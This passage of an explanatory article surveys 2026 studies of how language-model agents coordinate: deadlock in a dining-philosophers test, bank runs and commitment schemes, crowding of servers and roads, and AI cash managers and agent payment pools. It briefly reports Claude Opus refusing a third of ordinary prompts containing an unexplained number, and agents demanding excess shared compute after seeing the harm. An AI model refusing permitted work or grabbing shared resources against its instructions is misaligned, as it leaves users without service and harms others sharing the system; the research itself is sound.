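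Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol determines whether agents block, not the model's ability. Their results are better evidence that the protocol matters than that the model's ability doesn't. They tested most of the changes on Gemini alone, with 20 runs each, and the five models' failure rates ranged from 25% to 90% under identical rules.

Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), five agents took turns in a shuffled order for five rounds. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 each blocked in 10% of 30 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%. The rules differed from those of the earlier test, so the figures do not show whether any company's models improved. A meal took three turns, so each agent could eat at most once. Claude's five agents averaged 2.6 meals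 between them. Mistral-Small 24B blocked in 17% of runs and its agents never ate, but it scored almost as well as Claude on a combined measure that gave most of its points for avoiding a blockage.

Software developers already run several agents on the same project. According to *CoAgent* (2026), current systems run one agent at a time, divide the files among agents in advance, or give each agent its own copy and merge the results. None of these methods requires an agent to hold one file while it waits for another, so a circular wait is unlikely. The risk could return if developers let agents lock files. *Position* (2026) recommends adapting locks and other database techniques for AI agents.

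### Agents that take their money out

The philosophers had a common goal, but in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) gave each agent its own money to protect. Their test, FRAIL, places copies of a model in three simulated financial settings. They ran each of seven models five times per setting.

In the bank run, 15 depositors have a total of 15 units in a bank and can withdraw in any of 12 rounds. A depositor who withdraws gets 1 per unit, while one who stays to the end gets 1.114 per unit if the bank survives. The bank has 1.125 in cash and 15.075 in long-term assets, which pay 1.131 per unit at the end but only 0.85 if sold early. Once the cash is gone, each unit withdrawn costs the bank 1.33 in future income (1.131 ÷ 0.85) but reduces what it owes at the end by only 1.114. The bank survives if withdrawals total at most 8.48 units.

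In the debt rollover scenario, eight creditors have lent to a borrower whose assets start to mature in round 4. The loans fall due in pairs in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. When a loan falls due, its creditor can demand repayment or extend it by a round. The borrower has little cash and gets only 0.70 per unit for assets it sells early, so it becomes insolvent immediately if both creditors in the first pair demand repayment.

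In a crowdfunding scenario, 15 backers can each pledge one unit of money to a project that needs 14. A backer's money earns 3% interest a round until they pledge it. After that it earns no interest, but the backer receives 1.15 units if the project launches.

In the basic version, agents cannot communicate and see only the previous round's totals. The bank failed in 27 of 35 runs (77%), the borrower in 29 of 35 (83%), and the crowdfunding project in 8 of 35 (23%). The bank never failed when the depositors were DeepSeek agents, but it failed every time with four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Five of the eight crowdfunding failures came from Claude Sonnet 5.

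A bank that delays a payment still owes the money and usually sends it later the same day, so the system can recover without loss. A depositor who withdraws takes money out for good and forces the bank to sell assets cheaply. A full run in FRAIL destroys about 23% of the value that the bank and its depositors could have had. In its bank run and debt rollover, as among El Kaissi's cautious banks, agents protect themselves because they fear what others will do, but the damage in FRAIL is more lasting.

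Crowdfunding is closer to payment delay, because backers lose little by waiting for others to go first. Most projects launched, but they took until round 3.4 on average when they could have launched in the first round.

The failure rates are not forecasts for real banks, because Fu and colleagues chose figures that made both success and failure possible and reminded depositors that heavy withdrawals might indicate greater risk. But the bank still usually failed when the researchers gave it more cash and better returns, surviving only 3 of 20 runs with the four models they tested.

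In another simulation, described in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Ruaño and Rajan, 2026), 81% of uninsured AI depositors withdrew, compared with 35% of insured ones. The agents clearly responded to the danger of loss, but many withdrew even when insurance protected them.

### Three kinds of promise

Fu and colleagues then let agents commit to leaving their money in place, or to pledging it in crowdfunding. Participation was voluntary, but the simulation enforced every commitment. They tested three arrangements:

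- Under paid commitments, the bank, borrower or project founder offers a bonus to agents who promise to stay. Those who accept cannot back out, and they receive the bonus only if the venture succeeds.
- Under central agreements, the same central party asks for commitments without paying. Agents can leave after giving one round's notice.
- In coalitions, the participants organise themselves. Members see how much the others have committed and can vote to publish the total. They must give notice to leave and cannot rejoin.

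The table shows how many of the 35 runs succeeded. The figures in brackets are the average payoff for everyone involved, from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best).

| | Bank run | Debt rollover | Crowdfunding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitments | 8 (0.22) | 6 (0.17) | 27 (0.79) |
| Paid commitments | 19 (0.51) | 18 (0.51) | 34 (0.82) |
| Central agreements | 25 (0.62) | 22 (0.63) | 30 (0.88) |
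| Coalitions | 26 (0.74) | 20 (0.56) | 30 (0.92) |

Paying for commitments helped, but it never produced the best average payoff. Bonuses add to what the bank owes, so promising a total of 0.75 would reduce the withdrawals it could survive from 8.48 units to about 5. The central parties made few offers. In the bank run, agents committed an average of 8.9 units under paid commitments, compared with 10.2 under central agreements and 11.9 in coalitions. In crowdfunding, paid commitments led to the most launches, but the launches happened hardly any earlier.

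Coalitions succeeded slightly more often than central agreements in bank runs and slightly less often in debt rollover. These rankings are more convincing in tests of four models under harsher financial conditions, where coalitions saved the bank in 15 of 20 runs and central agreements in 6. In debt rollover, central agreements succeeded in 16 of 20 runs and coalitions in 5.

Fu and colleagues explain this only in general terms. They say that the settings differ in timing and structure, and that the best arrangement secures commitments in the most vulnerable rounds. The rules suggest a more specific reason. In debt rollover, two creditors can ruin the borrower in the first round, and under a central agreement the borrower can approach them directly. In a bank run, any depositor can leave at any time, so the total amount committed matters more than who commits first, and coalitions attracted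 the largest total.

Early commitment mattered under every arrangement. When agents committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds, 82% of trials succeeded, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. This is partly because once depositors have locked in 6.52 of the bank's 15 units (43%), the others can withdraw at most 8.48, which the bank can survive if it has promised no bonuses.

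Commitments also seem to have reassured the other agents. Depositors who had not committed put their chance of withdrawing at around 20% when there was a coalition, while in the basic version it rose towards 53%. However, the arrangements also gave agents more recent information, which may explain part of the difference.

### Agreement without negotiation

Another experiment had much better results with smaller models. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) had two to six simulated robots divide up an equal number of destinations on a grid. The aim was for the last robot to arrive as soon as possible. Each robot's model ranked the destinations, and the robots exchanged these rankings once. If two or more robots chose the same destination, each separately named the robot that should have it.

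For example, robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. If robot 1 takes G, the group needs 8 steps, because robot 2 has to go to H. If robot 2 takes G, the group needs only 5. Both robots see all these distances, so both should name robot 2 for G, even though robot 1 is closer.

If the robots disagree, they wait one step and try again. If they disagree a second time, the program picks one at random, so no conflict can last indefinitely, however badly the models choose.

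The experiment produced 8,511 conflicts, 82% of them between two robots. Five of the seven models agreed on the first attempt in more than 90% of conflicts, and the best, Gemma 4 12B, did so in 99%. The other two, both Llama models, agreed in only 71% and 61%. Two robots choosing at random would agree half the time. With all seven models, the robots finished sooner on average than under a fixed rule that gave the goal to the lowest-numbered robot, by 0.28 to 2.76 steps.

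### Why the philosophers did worse than the robots

Reasoning alike helps copies of a model give the same answer, which is all the robots had to do, but makes it harder for them to act differently from one another, as the philosophers had to. The robots did go to different places, but only because the experiment turned that problem into a vote on a single name.

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, tested this difference directly with two copies of one model. The pair completed 97% of runs when they had to choose the same target at the same time, but only 41% when they had to choose different ones. In a smaller test without randomness, naming one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not help them divide the targets. When the instructions also asked each agent to work out what the task required and which part belonged to its role, the pair succeeded in 99% of runs.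 The philosophers had names too, but the Gemini agents avoided blocking one another only when their instructions or several rounds of talk gave them a way to act differently.

The robots also had a clear reason to choose the same name. They all saw the distances and the payoff for each agreement, and the experimenters had removed the usual randomness from the models' replies. Being identical helps less when nothing favours one answer. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which one agent sees a cat or a dog and can use a light to tell its partner which it saw, but the two have not agreed what the light means. The agent can instead pay to reveal the animal, which is the safe option. GPT-5.2 paid about 75% of the time. After the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, it paid only about 5% of the time and otherwise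 relied on the light, although the copies had no consistent idea of what the light meant.

FRAIL's agents faced a further difficulty because their interests could conflict. The robots all received the same payoff, so none gained by misjudging the others, but a depositor who expects a run does better to withdraw first. An enforceable promise from others could stop such a depositor, but clearer information about the best joint outcome might not.

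### Stronger models

Some stronger models appear to be better than weaker ones at acting differently from their copies. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu et al., 2026) tested 13 models in simple games without communication. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 for the result of a standard game-theoretic equilibrium. When two copies of a model had to choose different actions, several small models scored below −0.5, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. Most of the small models did badly in larger groups. Because of the cost, the researchers did not test their two leading models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, in those groups.

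The most recent models did well when *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) tested cooperation between strangers. Each model wrote a program to play a cooperative game, and the researchers paired that program with one from a separate run. In one layout of a cooking game with a shared kitchen, players trained by an older method scored 172 with their usual partners but 36 with strangers. The corresponding scores were 200 and 196 for programs by Claude Fable 5.1, and 198 and 191 for those by GPT-6 Astra.

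Hayler and colleagues had found that programs written by older models, including GPT-5.2, often failed with unfamiliar partners even in simpler games. But the older models wrote their programs in one attempt, while the newer ones could test and revise theirs by playing both sides. Better models may therefore not be the only reason for the improvement. The agents playing philosophers in DPBench could not practice beforehand, and their first moves could cause a deadlock.

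## Do AI agents given the same information crowd the same resource?

AI agents can also fail without waiting for one another. If they all read the same report and draw the same conclusion, they may all rush to the same server or road at once, overloading it and leaving another idle. Unlike the philosophers, these agents don't hold anything that another one needs.

The economist Brian Arthur described the problem in 1994 using El Farol, a bar that people enjoy only when it is not too crowded. If everyone expects a quiet evening, everyone goes and the bar fills up, so a forecast that they all believe turns out wrong.

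### Two servers and an out-of-date report

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of 16 agents one job to run on either of two simulated servers, A and B. In each of four rounds, every agent sent its job to A, sent it to B, or waited. The agents chose at the same time and could not communicate. If a server received more jobs than it could process, a lottery decided which it accepted, and the rejected agents could try again in the next round. Each agent's instructions were to finish its own job before the deadline, and the group was given no common goal.

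In a version without a breakdown, server A could process six jobs a round and server B two. GPT-6 Luna agents could see how many requests each server had received, accepted and rejected in the previous round. In all 12 groups, the 16 agents first chose A, the ten that A rejected switched to B, and the eight that B rejected went back to A. Each group took four rounds to finish its 16 jobs, completing six, two, six and two. If the agents had filled both servers every round, they would have finished in two rounds.

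Each of the ten rejected agents could see that nobody had used B in the previous round, so all ten tried it at once. When the researchers hid the request counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

In the main experiment, A was out of service for the first two rounds and recovered for the third. The status report was two rounds out of date, so it still listed A as unavailable in the last two rounds. Seeing the request counts helped here, because if one agent got a job through A in the third round, the others could see this from the counts in time for the fourth. In one version, Claude Haiku 5.5 agents missed 20% of deadlines when they could see the counts and 74% when they could not.

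But some agent had to try A first. The researchers added a 69-word note explaining that A might start out of service, recover once and then stay available. The note didn't give the recovery time, but with it Luna agents missed 7% of deadlines, down from 61%. With a note of similar length that only repeated existing rules, they missed 52%.

### Six jobs where eight were possible

Ezaki and colleagues scripted the first three rounds to study what happens after a discovery. The script sent every agent to B for two rounds, which completed four jobs, then sent one agent to A and 11 to B, which completed three more. Nine agents remained for the last round, when A could take six jobs and B two. The researchers showed all nine a record of the one success at A, along with the note about recovery.

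All nine Haiku agents chose A in all 24 runs. If *m* agents choose A and *b* choose B, the number of jobs completed is

min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2).

With nine agents at A and none at B, the total is 6 + 0 = 6, whereas seven at A and two at B would have given 6 + 2 = 8. The record still helped somewhat. Haiku groups that saw it missed 19% of all deadlines, while those that didn't missed about 30%.

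Each bank in the prisoner's dilemma gained by waiting, but the Haiku agents had no such reason to crowd together. An agent that joins eight others at A has a six in nine chance of finishing its job, while one that switches to B alone is certain to finish. The agents were not told at first that nine of them remained, but every Haiku agent still chose A when the researchers told them.

Agents with identical instructions cannot assign themselves to different servers, but they could have done better by choosing at random. If each had independently chosen A with a probability of 74%, they would have completed 7.4 jobs on average. None of the five models tested reached this level after seeing the record. Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request to A and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent about two-thirds of its requests to B, the smaller server, and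 completed 4.9 jobs.

### Why different numbers helped

The researchers next added a random number between 0 and 1 to the agents' prompts, without saying what it was for. All nine agents received the same number in some groups, and each received a different one in others. Both kinds of group used the same 24 numbers equally often, so they differed only in whether the agents shared a number.

| Average jobs completed, out of 8 | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
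|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol apparently used the number to choose a server. In a separate test, Sol agents with a number below 0.7 never chose B, while two-thirds of those with a higher number did. If nine agents have different random numbers, an average of 2.7 have one above 0.7, so about 1.8 choose B. B has room for two. When all nine have the same number, they tend to choose the same server. In 17 of 24 such groups, every Sol agent chose A. In the other seven, most chose B, and the group completed only two to four jobs.

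Sol agents sent 74% of their requests to A when given a common number and 73% when given different ones. The loss came from agents in the same group making the same choice, which these percentages don't show.

Giving agents a number without explaining its purpose did not reliably help. Haiku ignored the number, and Opus refused a third of the requests that contained one. An explicit rule worked for Sol and Haiku but not for Luna. When the instructions sent agents with a number below 0.22 to B and the rest to A, Sol and Haiku followed them exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. A rule that directed only the agents with low numbers made Luna's results worse, because many of the agents left free to choose also went to B. Luna did no better under the full rule. Even groups that followed the full rule exactly averaged fewer than eight jobs, because the number of agents with low numbers varies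 from group to group. Completing eight every time requires either assigning each agent a server or giving the agents another round.

The numbers must also differ in the digits the agents use. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), the same three researchers gave groups of four agents the goal of having one-third of them take part in an activity. When all four saw the same long random identifier, GPT-6 Sol groups chose unanimously 91% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash groups 88%, compared with about 20% if the agents had chosen independently. The answers were consistent with the agents reading the identifier as a large number and taking part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range.

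When each agent had its own random identifier, the groups did about as well as if the agents had chosen independently at random. However, one common type of identifier begins with the time it was created. Four agents with different identifiers created in the same millisecond had nearly the same leading digits, which put them all in the lowest third, and more than 90% took part. Telling agents to choose randomly and independently also did little to help. Groups with a shared identifier were still unanimous 61% of the time for Sol and 69% for Gemini.

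Mixing models from different companies may not help much either. When Sol and two Gemini models saw the same identifiers, they gave the same answer 91% to 95% of the time, against 53% expected by chance. Ezaki and colleagues did not test groups that combined these models. Models that followed other rules agreed less often, so the benefit of mixing probably depends on which models are combined.

### A traffic warning that backfired

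Telling agents to think about what others will do can make crowding worse. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), 50 GPT-5.4 mini agents chose between two identical roads every day. A road used by *n* agents took 20 + 80 × *n*/50 minutes, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. Each agent knew its own recent travel times, and all received the same daily message.

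| Daily message | Average travel time |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| The name of yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers might switch to that road | 95 minutes |

Without a message, the agents swung between the roads. In one run, they began with 21 on one road and 29 on the other. Nearly everyone on the slower road then switched at once, and within two days the split was 2 to 48. With the warning, about 96% stayed on the crowded road, and they often gave as a reason that other drivers would switch. When 47 agents use one road and three use the other, the crowded road takes 95 minutes. An agent that switched alone would have cut its trip to 26 minutes, but none of the ten groups escaped this pattern in 100 days.

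Warning only some agents worked better than warning all of them or none. In groups of 20, travel took 71 minutes when everyone received travel times and nobody was warned, 65 when five received the warning instead, and 95 when all 20 did. About 70% of agents that saw travel times chose the road that had been less crowded, compared with 4% of those that got the warning. If 30% received the warning, about 50% of all agents would choose that road (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 4%).

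Groups of 20 people averaged 62 minutes whether they had the travel times or the warning. Some people consistently followed the tip and others consistently avoided it, so their choices roughly balanced, whereas nearly all the warned agents avoided it. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes and the agents averaged 80. A firm that relied on such an agent could therefore do worse than its competitors even if the whole system ran tolerably well.

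The size of the effect depends on the model. The warning added only three to five minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 mini took 70 to 75 minutes under the warning. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded one road at its default reasoning setting even with only the tip, and took 92 minutes. It seems to have inferred without the warning that others might follow the tip.

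The format of a report can matter as well as its content. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026), 17 agents with no goal moved around a circle after reading where the others were. GPT-5.4 mini agents bunched together in all 12 runs when given a few summary numbers about the positions, and in none when given a histogram. Claude agents did the reverse when each move was large. The histogram also contained more detail, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of layout on the group. In tests of single decisions, though, putting the same numbers in a table changed some of GPT's answers. An operator that redesigns a status page could therefore unintentionally change how closely agents move together.

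### Seven small models and one scarce resource

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) examines how crowding depends on a resource's capacity. Seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource that has room for *C* of them, where *C* ranges from 1 to 6. If more than *C* try to use it, the resource overloads. An agent gains a point if it uses the resource when there is room or holds back during an overload. Otherwise, it loses a point.

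Each agent runs on a small language model, which reads recent attendance figures and predicts the next one. A program turns this prediction into a probability that there will be room. The agent also has a disposition, a number that determines how far it follows the prediction or does the opposite. Johnson compared five populations:

- agents that choose at random, each with a probability of *C*/7
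- identical models that adjust their dispositions as they learn from their scores
- different models that do not learn
- different models that learn
- different models that learn and also form groups with agents of similar disposition.

The results depended on whether *C* was below or above about half the number of agents. Below that point, random choice caused the fewest overloads, followed by different models, different models that learned, and identical models that learned. Above it, different models that learned almost never overloaded the resource.

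The sizes of the groups explain much of this. The seven agents typically split into three that followed their predictions, three that opposed them and one in between. Three agents acting together overload a resource with room for two, but they fit into one with room for four. The variance of attendance, a measure of how widely it swings, grows with the sum of the squared group sizes. For groups of three, three and one, the sum is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, compared with 49 if all seven acted together and 7 if they all acted independently.

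The same arithmetic explains why forming groups had opposite effects depending on capacity. When room was scarce, groups stopped a larger crowd from forming, but when there was plenty of room, they made attendance swing more than necessary. In a test with 15 agents, forming groups cut the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when there was room for 40% of the agents and raised it by 8.9 points when there was room for 67%.

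Whether diversity hurts under scarcity depends on what it is compared with. Johnson describes the random population as identical models, but its results come from a formula for independent coin flips, with the odds set using *C*, which the other agents never see. Running identical models together might give a very different result. Populations of different models that learned did worse than the coin flips, but they overloaded a scarce resource less often than populations of identical models that learned.

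Attendance stayed around three or four even when there was room for more, so the learning agents avoided overloads partly by leaving places empty. Agents choosing at random, with odds set to fill the resource on average, would often exceed its capacity. With room for five of the seven agents, they would overload it about 36% of the time.

The models had only 124 million to 410 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a language model, and date from around 2019 to 2023. They could continue a sequence of digits but could not reason about the other agents. Johnson also wrote the rules for learning and forming groups. The experiment is better evidence about how group size interacts with capacity than about how current AI agents behave. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) found a related threshold. Language-model agents sharing an energy reserve began to draw too much from it once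 their demand exceeded its refill rate.

### Tests on larger models

In a companion study, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) used commercial models that could read the rules. They told groups of three or four agents how many players there were and how much room the resource had. With four agents and room for two, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 53.8%. Agents deciding by coin flip would have overloaded it in 31.25%.

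Mori and Johnson attribute the excess to agents that reason alike. If each of *N* agents requests the resource with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two agents' choices is *ρ*, the variance of total demand is

*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*].

When four agents' choices have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of demand is 2.5 times what it would be if they chose independently.

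The larger models must also have made too many requests overall, because correlation alone cannot explain how often they overloaded the resource. An overload in this test means that at least three agents made a request. If that happened in 72.5% of rounds, average demand was at least 3 × 0.725, or about 2.2 requests per round, which is more than the resource could supply. The agents' instructions probably contributed, since the researchers gave many of them a personality. In tests with three agents and room for one, groups of "optimists" overloaded the resource in 89% of rounds, while cautious groups did so in 25%.

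The researchers acknowledge that the runs with larger and smaller models also differed in other ways, so the results do not show that greater ability caused the extra overloads. Every run in the comparison also had room for exactly half the agents, so it could not test whether larger models do well when there is plenty of room, as Johnson's small models did.

### When every agent asks for more

Agents can also overload a resource knowingly. In one of the experiments in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), five agents share a server with 20 units of computing power. Each requests between 2 and 8 units per round and does its task better with more. If the requests exceed 20, the server gives each agent

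its request × (20 / total requests)².

If all five ask for 4, each gets 4. If one asks for 8 instead, the requests total 24, and that agent gets about 5.6 while the others get about 2.8 each. If all five ask for 8, each gets only 2. Under this formula, an agent gets more by asking for more, whatever the others do. The agents therefore face the same prisoner's dilemma as two banks that must post costly collateral.

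Huang and colleagues tried three sets of instructions. The first put each agent's own task ahead of staying within the limit, the second reversed that order, and the third gave no order. The second and third led to less waste than the first, but requests exceeded capacity under all three. After each round, a report showed the agents their allocations and how much the server had cut, but some still refused to ask for less. A private number would not solve this, because the agents already know what would be best for the group and gain by not doing it. The system would need to limit requests or charge for them.

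### When does more information help?

Information helps most when agents are overlooking something useful and there is enough room for all of them to act on it. For the two servers, Ezaki and colleagues calculate how many jobs a group loses if everyone chooses A. With *n* jobs left, *h* rounds to go, and capacities of *a* and *b*, the loss is

min(*n*, *h* × (*a* + *b*)) − min(*n*, *h* × *a*).

With nine jobs, one round and capacities of six and two, at most eight jobs can be completed. If every agent chooses A, only six are, so the loss is two. The loss falls to zero with six jobs, because A can handle them all, or with nine jobs and two rounds, because the jobs left over from the first round can be completed in the second. Haiku agents still all chose A in these easier cases and lost nothing. Acting in unison therefore does no harm when there is spare capacity or time to try again, just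 as gridlock matters less when banks have ample liquidity.

Agents given the same information crowd a resource when they receive it at the same time, interpret it alike and must act before seeing what the others do, and when the resource is too small for all of them. Withholding the information is often no better. Drivers who received no message had trips as long as those who received the warning, and most Haiku jobs missed their deadlines when the request counts were hidden. A more promising approach is to give every agent the facts it needs, along with something that differs between agents, such as a role or a random number with a rule for using it. Engineers similarly add random delays so that computers do not all retry a failed request at once.

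Unlike jobs sent to a server at the same moment, which compete for space, simultaneous payments can offset one another, as they do among Norwegian banks at 1 p.m. AI agents that all paid at once could therefore save liquidity. Regulators worry about correlated behaviour, which is more dangerous when the agents all react to the same warning by holding back their payments.

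## What happens when AI agents manage payments?

A language model acting as a bank's cash manager may hold back payments as a precaution, even when the danger is unlikely. Aldasoro and Desai found this in 2025 when they gave o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, three short descriptions of a bank's position and asked what it would do. The model had no access to a payment system, and the prompts did not describe any real system's rules.

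### One model as cash manager

| Situation in the prompt | Usual answer | Runs with that answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bank has $10 and two payments of $1 waiting. An urgent payment of $10 may come up in the next period. | Delay both payments | 10 of 10 |
| The bank has $10 and payments of $1 and $2 waiting. It has a 90% chance of receiving $2 now and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next period. | Send the $1 and hold the $2 | 9 of 10 |
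| The bank must choose how much liquidity to post, at a cost of 1.5%. It owes $5 in the first period and has a 90% chance of an urgent $10 payment in the second. In each period it has a 99% chance of receiving $5. | Post $5 | 8 of 10 |

In the first scenario, Aldasoro and Desai lowered the chance of the urgent payment in steps. At 0.5%, the model still delayed both small payments in all ten runs, and at 0.1% it did so in seven. A delay at 0.5% makes sense only if missing the urgent payment costs more than 200 times as much as delaying the two small ones. The prompt gave no costs, so it provided no basis for that ratio. Changing the amounts from dollars to billions, or replacing "urgent" with "important", made no difference.

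Aldasoro and Desai concede that the second answer is not fully optimal. Whether the bank sends the $1 payment or the $2 payment, it can cover the urgent payment if the expected $2 arrives and will fall short if it doesn't. Sending the $2 payment would therefore have settled more without increasing the risk of a shortfall.

The third answer was probably the cheapest, but its reasoning was flawed. Posting $5 costs 7.5 cents. Posting $10 costs twice as much and helps only if an expected payment fails to arrive, which has about a 2% chance of happening. The model counted only the case in which both payments failed, and it estimated a 0.045% chance of having to borrow. One missing payment would also force it to borrow if the urgent payment came up, so the chance is about 1.8%.

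The answers varied more as the scenarios became more complex, with the number of identical answers falling from ten in ten runs to eight. With so few runs, the drop could be chance, but Aldasoro and Desai cite it in the later journal version of the paper as a reason for benchmarks and further testing. They also had a newer model fill in an online questionnaire on its own. The model tended to request human help with suspicious instructions, such as several $50 million transfers from a client that usually sent $1 million to $5 million.

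### The same answer at every bank

Each of these tests involved only one agent. The other banks appeared only as probabilities, so they could not respond when the agent held back payments to them.

Suppose instead that two banks use the model. Each has $10, owes the other bank two payments of $1, and may face an urgent payment of $10 later. Judging by the first scenario, both would hold their payments. If both paid, each would send and receive $2 and still have the $10 it wanted to keep.

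Consistent decisions are useful when one bank uses an AI cash manager, but they could cause problems when many banks use the same model. If the model gives the same answer in ten separate runs, ten banks using it in the same situation would probably act alike. If they all saw a small chance of an urgent payment, they would probably all hold back payments at once.

The tests also don't measure how much more money a bank wants to keep after an expected payment fails to arrive, which determines whether the banks in El Kaissi's model can freeze. In the second scenario, for example, the AI model answers before it learns whether the $2 has arrived.

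In a later policy brief, Aldasoro and Desai recommend simulating many agents together, with queues and gridlock, before any system-wide use. No one appears to have published such a test with language models yet. Castro and colleagues simulated two learning banks that paid each other, but the banks were small neural networks. Fu and colleagues used language models, but as depositors, creditors and backers, not as banks that pay one another.

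### How agents pay today

AI agents already make payments, mostly small purchases of data, computing and goods. They use several new schemes:

- x402 takes its name from a long-unused web code, 402, meaning "payment required". A website sends the code in reply to an agent's request, and the agent pays in a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar.
- AP2, a protocol from Google, attaches a digitally signed mandate to each payment. The mandate records what the user has allowed the agent to do and up to what limit.
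- Card networks have adapted their own systems. According to the Atlanta Fed's *Big firms bet on agentic artificial intelligence in payments* (2025), Mastercard launched Agent Pay in spring 2025, and Visa released a protocol that uses cryptographic signatures to show merchants that an agent is genuine.

The volume of real activity is hard to judge. *AgentBank* (Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 136.7 million x402 payments in 280 days on Base, a public blockchain, but most of them were fictitious or operators' internal transfers.

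The same data suggest that these payments are very different from payments between banks. The three largest recipients received more than half of the payments, and recipients rarely passed money on. When money flows one way, from buyers to sellers, few payments can offset each other, so gridlock is unlikely. If an agent fails to pay, the more likely reason is that its wallet is empty.

### Why a wallet for each agent ties up money

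When each agent has its own wallet, that wallet has to hold enough for the agent's busiest day. Most of the money then sits idle, because agents spend in bursts and rarely all at once. AgentBank is a prototype that instead pools the money in a shared bank, which runs as a program on a blockchain and gives each agent an account to spend from. A payment between two accounts only changes their balances, so the bank needs ready cash only for payments and withdrawals that leave the bank, and it can invest the rest.

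The saving depends on how closely the agents' spending moves together. Suppose one agent's daily spending typically swings by *s* around its average. For *N* agents that share a pool, the swing per agent is about

*s* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between any two agents' spending. With 1,000 unrelated agents, the swing per agent is only about 3% of *s*. With a correlation of 0.2 it is about 45%, and adding more agents barely reduces it, because a surge that affects everyone cannot cancel out. Xiang and colleagues found that this formula can understate the reserve a pool needs by as much as 29%, since shared surges are larger than the usual bell curve implies.

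A simulation of 1,000 agents, ten to each owner, measured how much idle money the agents needed to meet a day's payments 99% of the time. AgentBank needed 77% less than separate wallets when the agents' spending was uncorrelated, 63% less at a correlation of 0.1, and 52% less at 0.3.

Owners could get part of this saving without a bank. Letting one owner's ten agents share a wallet cut idle money by 23% to 46%, and AgentBank left 38% to 58% less money idle than shared wallets did. The spending patterns were invented, because so much of the recorded x402 activity is not real demand. If agents given the same information tend to act alike, as they did in the crowding experiments, AgentBank's saving could be near the lower end of the range or below it.

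### The April 2026 freeze

Pooled money is useful only if the bank can get it back from its investments in time. On 18 April 2026, an attack on KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency service, set off a rush for cash in Aave, a lending market that runs on blockchains. The cash that lenders could withdraw from Aave's main market for the stablecoin USDC fell from $534 million to less than $25,000. It stayed that low for four days, and lenders could not withdraw $1.89 billion.

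AgentBank was not in use at the time. Xiang and colleagues replayed the freeze with their simulated agents, using the market's actual daily figures. They assumed AgentBank had invested in this market and that its customers withdrew either 10% or 25% of their deposits within a day and halved their usual top-ups for several days.

Agents that kept all their money in Aave's interest-bearing tokens fared worst. With the 10% withdrawals, 6.5% of their payments by value failed, and 4.8% failed even without a shock. AgentBank did better because it kept some cash in reserve. With a reserve of 10% of deposits, 0.4% of payments failed under the smaller shock and 3.9% under the larger one. A reserve of 15% prevented every failure under the smaller shock, and a reserve of 30% did so under the larger one.

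A larger reserve was safer but lowered the bank's return, from 4.24% a year with a 10% reserve to 3.30% with a 30% reserve. Wallets that held USDC directly would have earned nothing, but the freeze would not have affected them. Pooling reduces the amount of idle money, but that money keeps payments going when investments freeze.

The main results also assume that AgentBank could take all the cash left in the market each hour. When it could take only 1% of that cash, failures with a 15% reserve rose from zero to 5.1%. Spreading the money over several markets helped a lot in April 2026, but a wider freeze could affect them all.

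Investing in US Treasury bills avoids this kind of freeze, but a Treasury-bill fund returns money only on business days, while agents make payments every day. To settle 99% of payments immediately, the bank needed a reserve of 20% instead of 5%.

When AgentBank runs short of funds, outgoing payments wait in order of arrival and expire after 24 hours. If the bank cannot cover the first payment, those behind it wait too, as in banks' fixed-order queues. AgentBank's queue has no offsetting algorithm, and adding one would help little because the recipients are outside the bank.

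### Runs at machine speed

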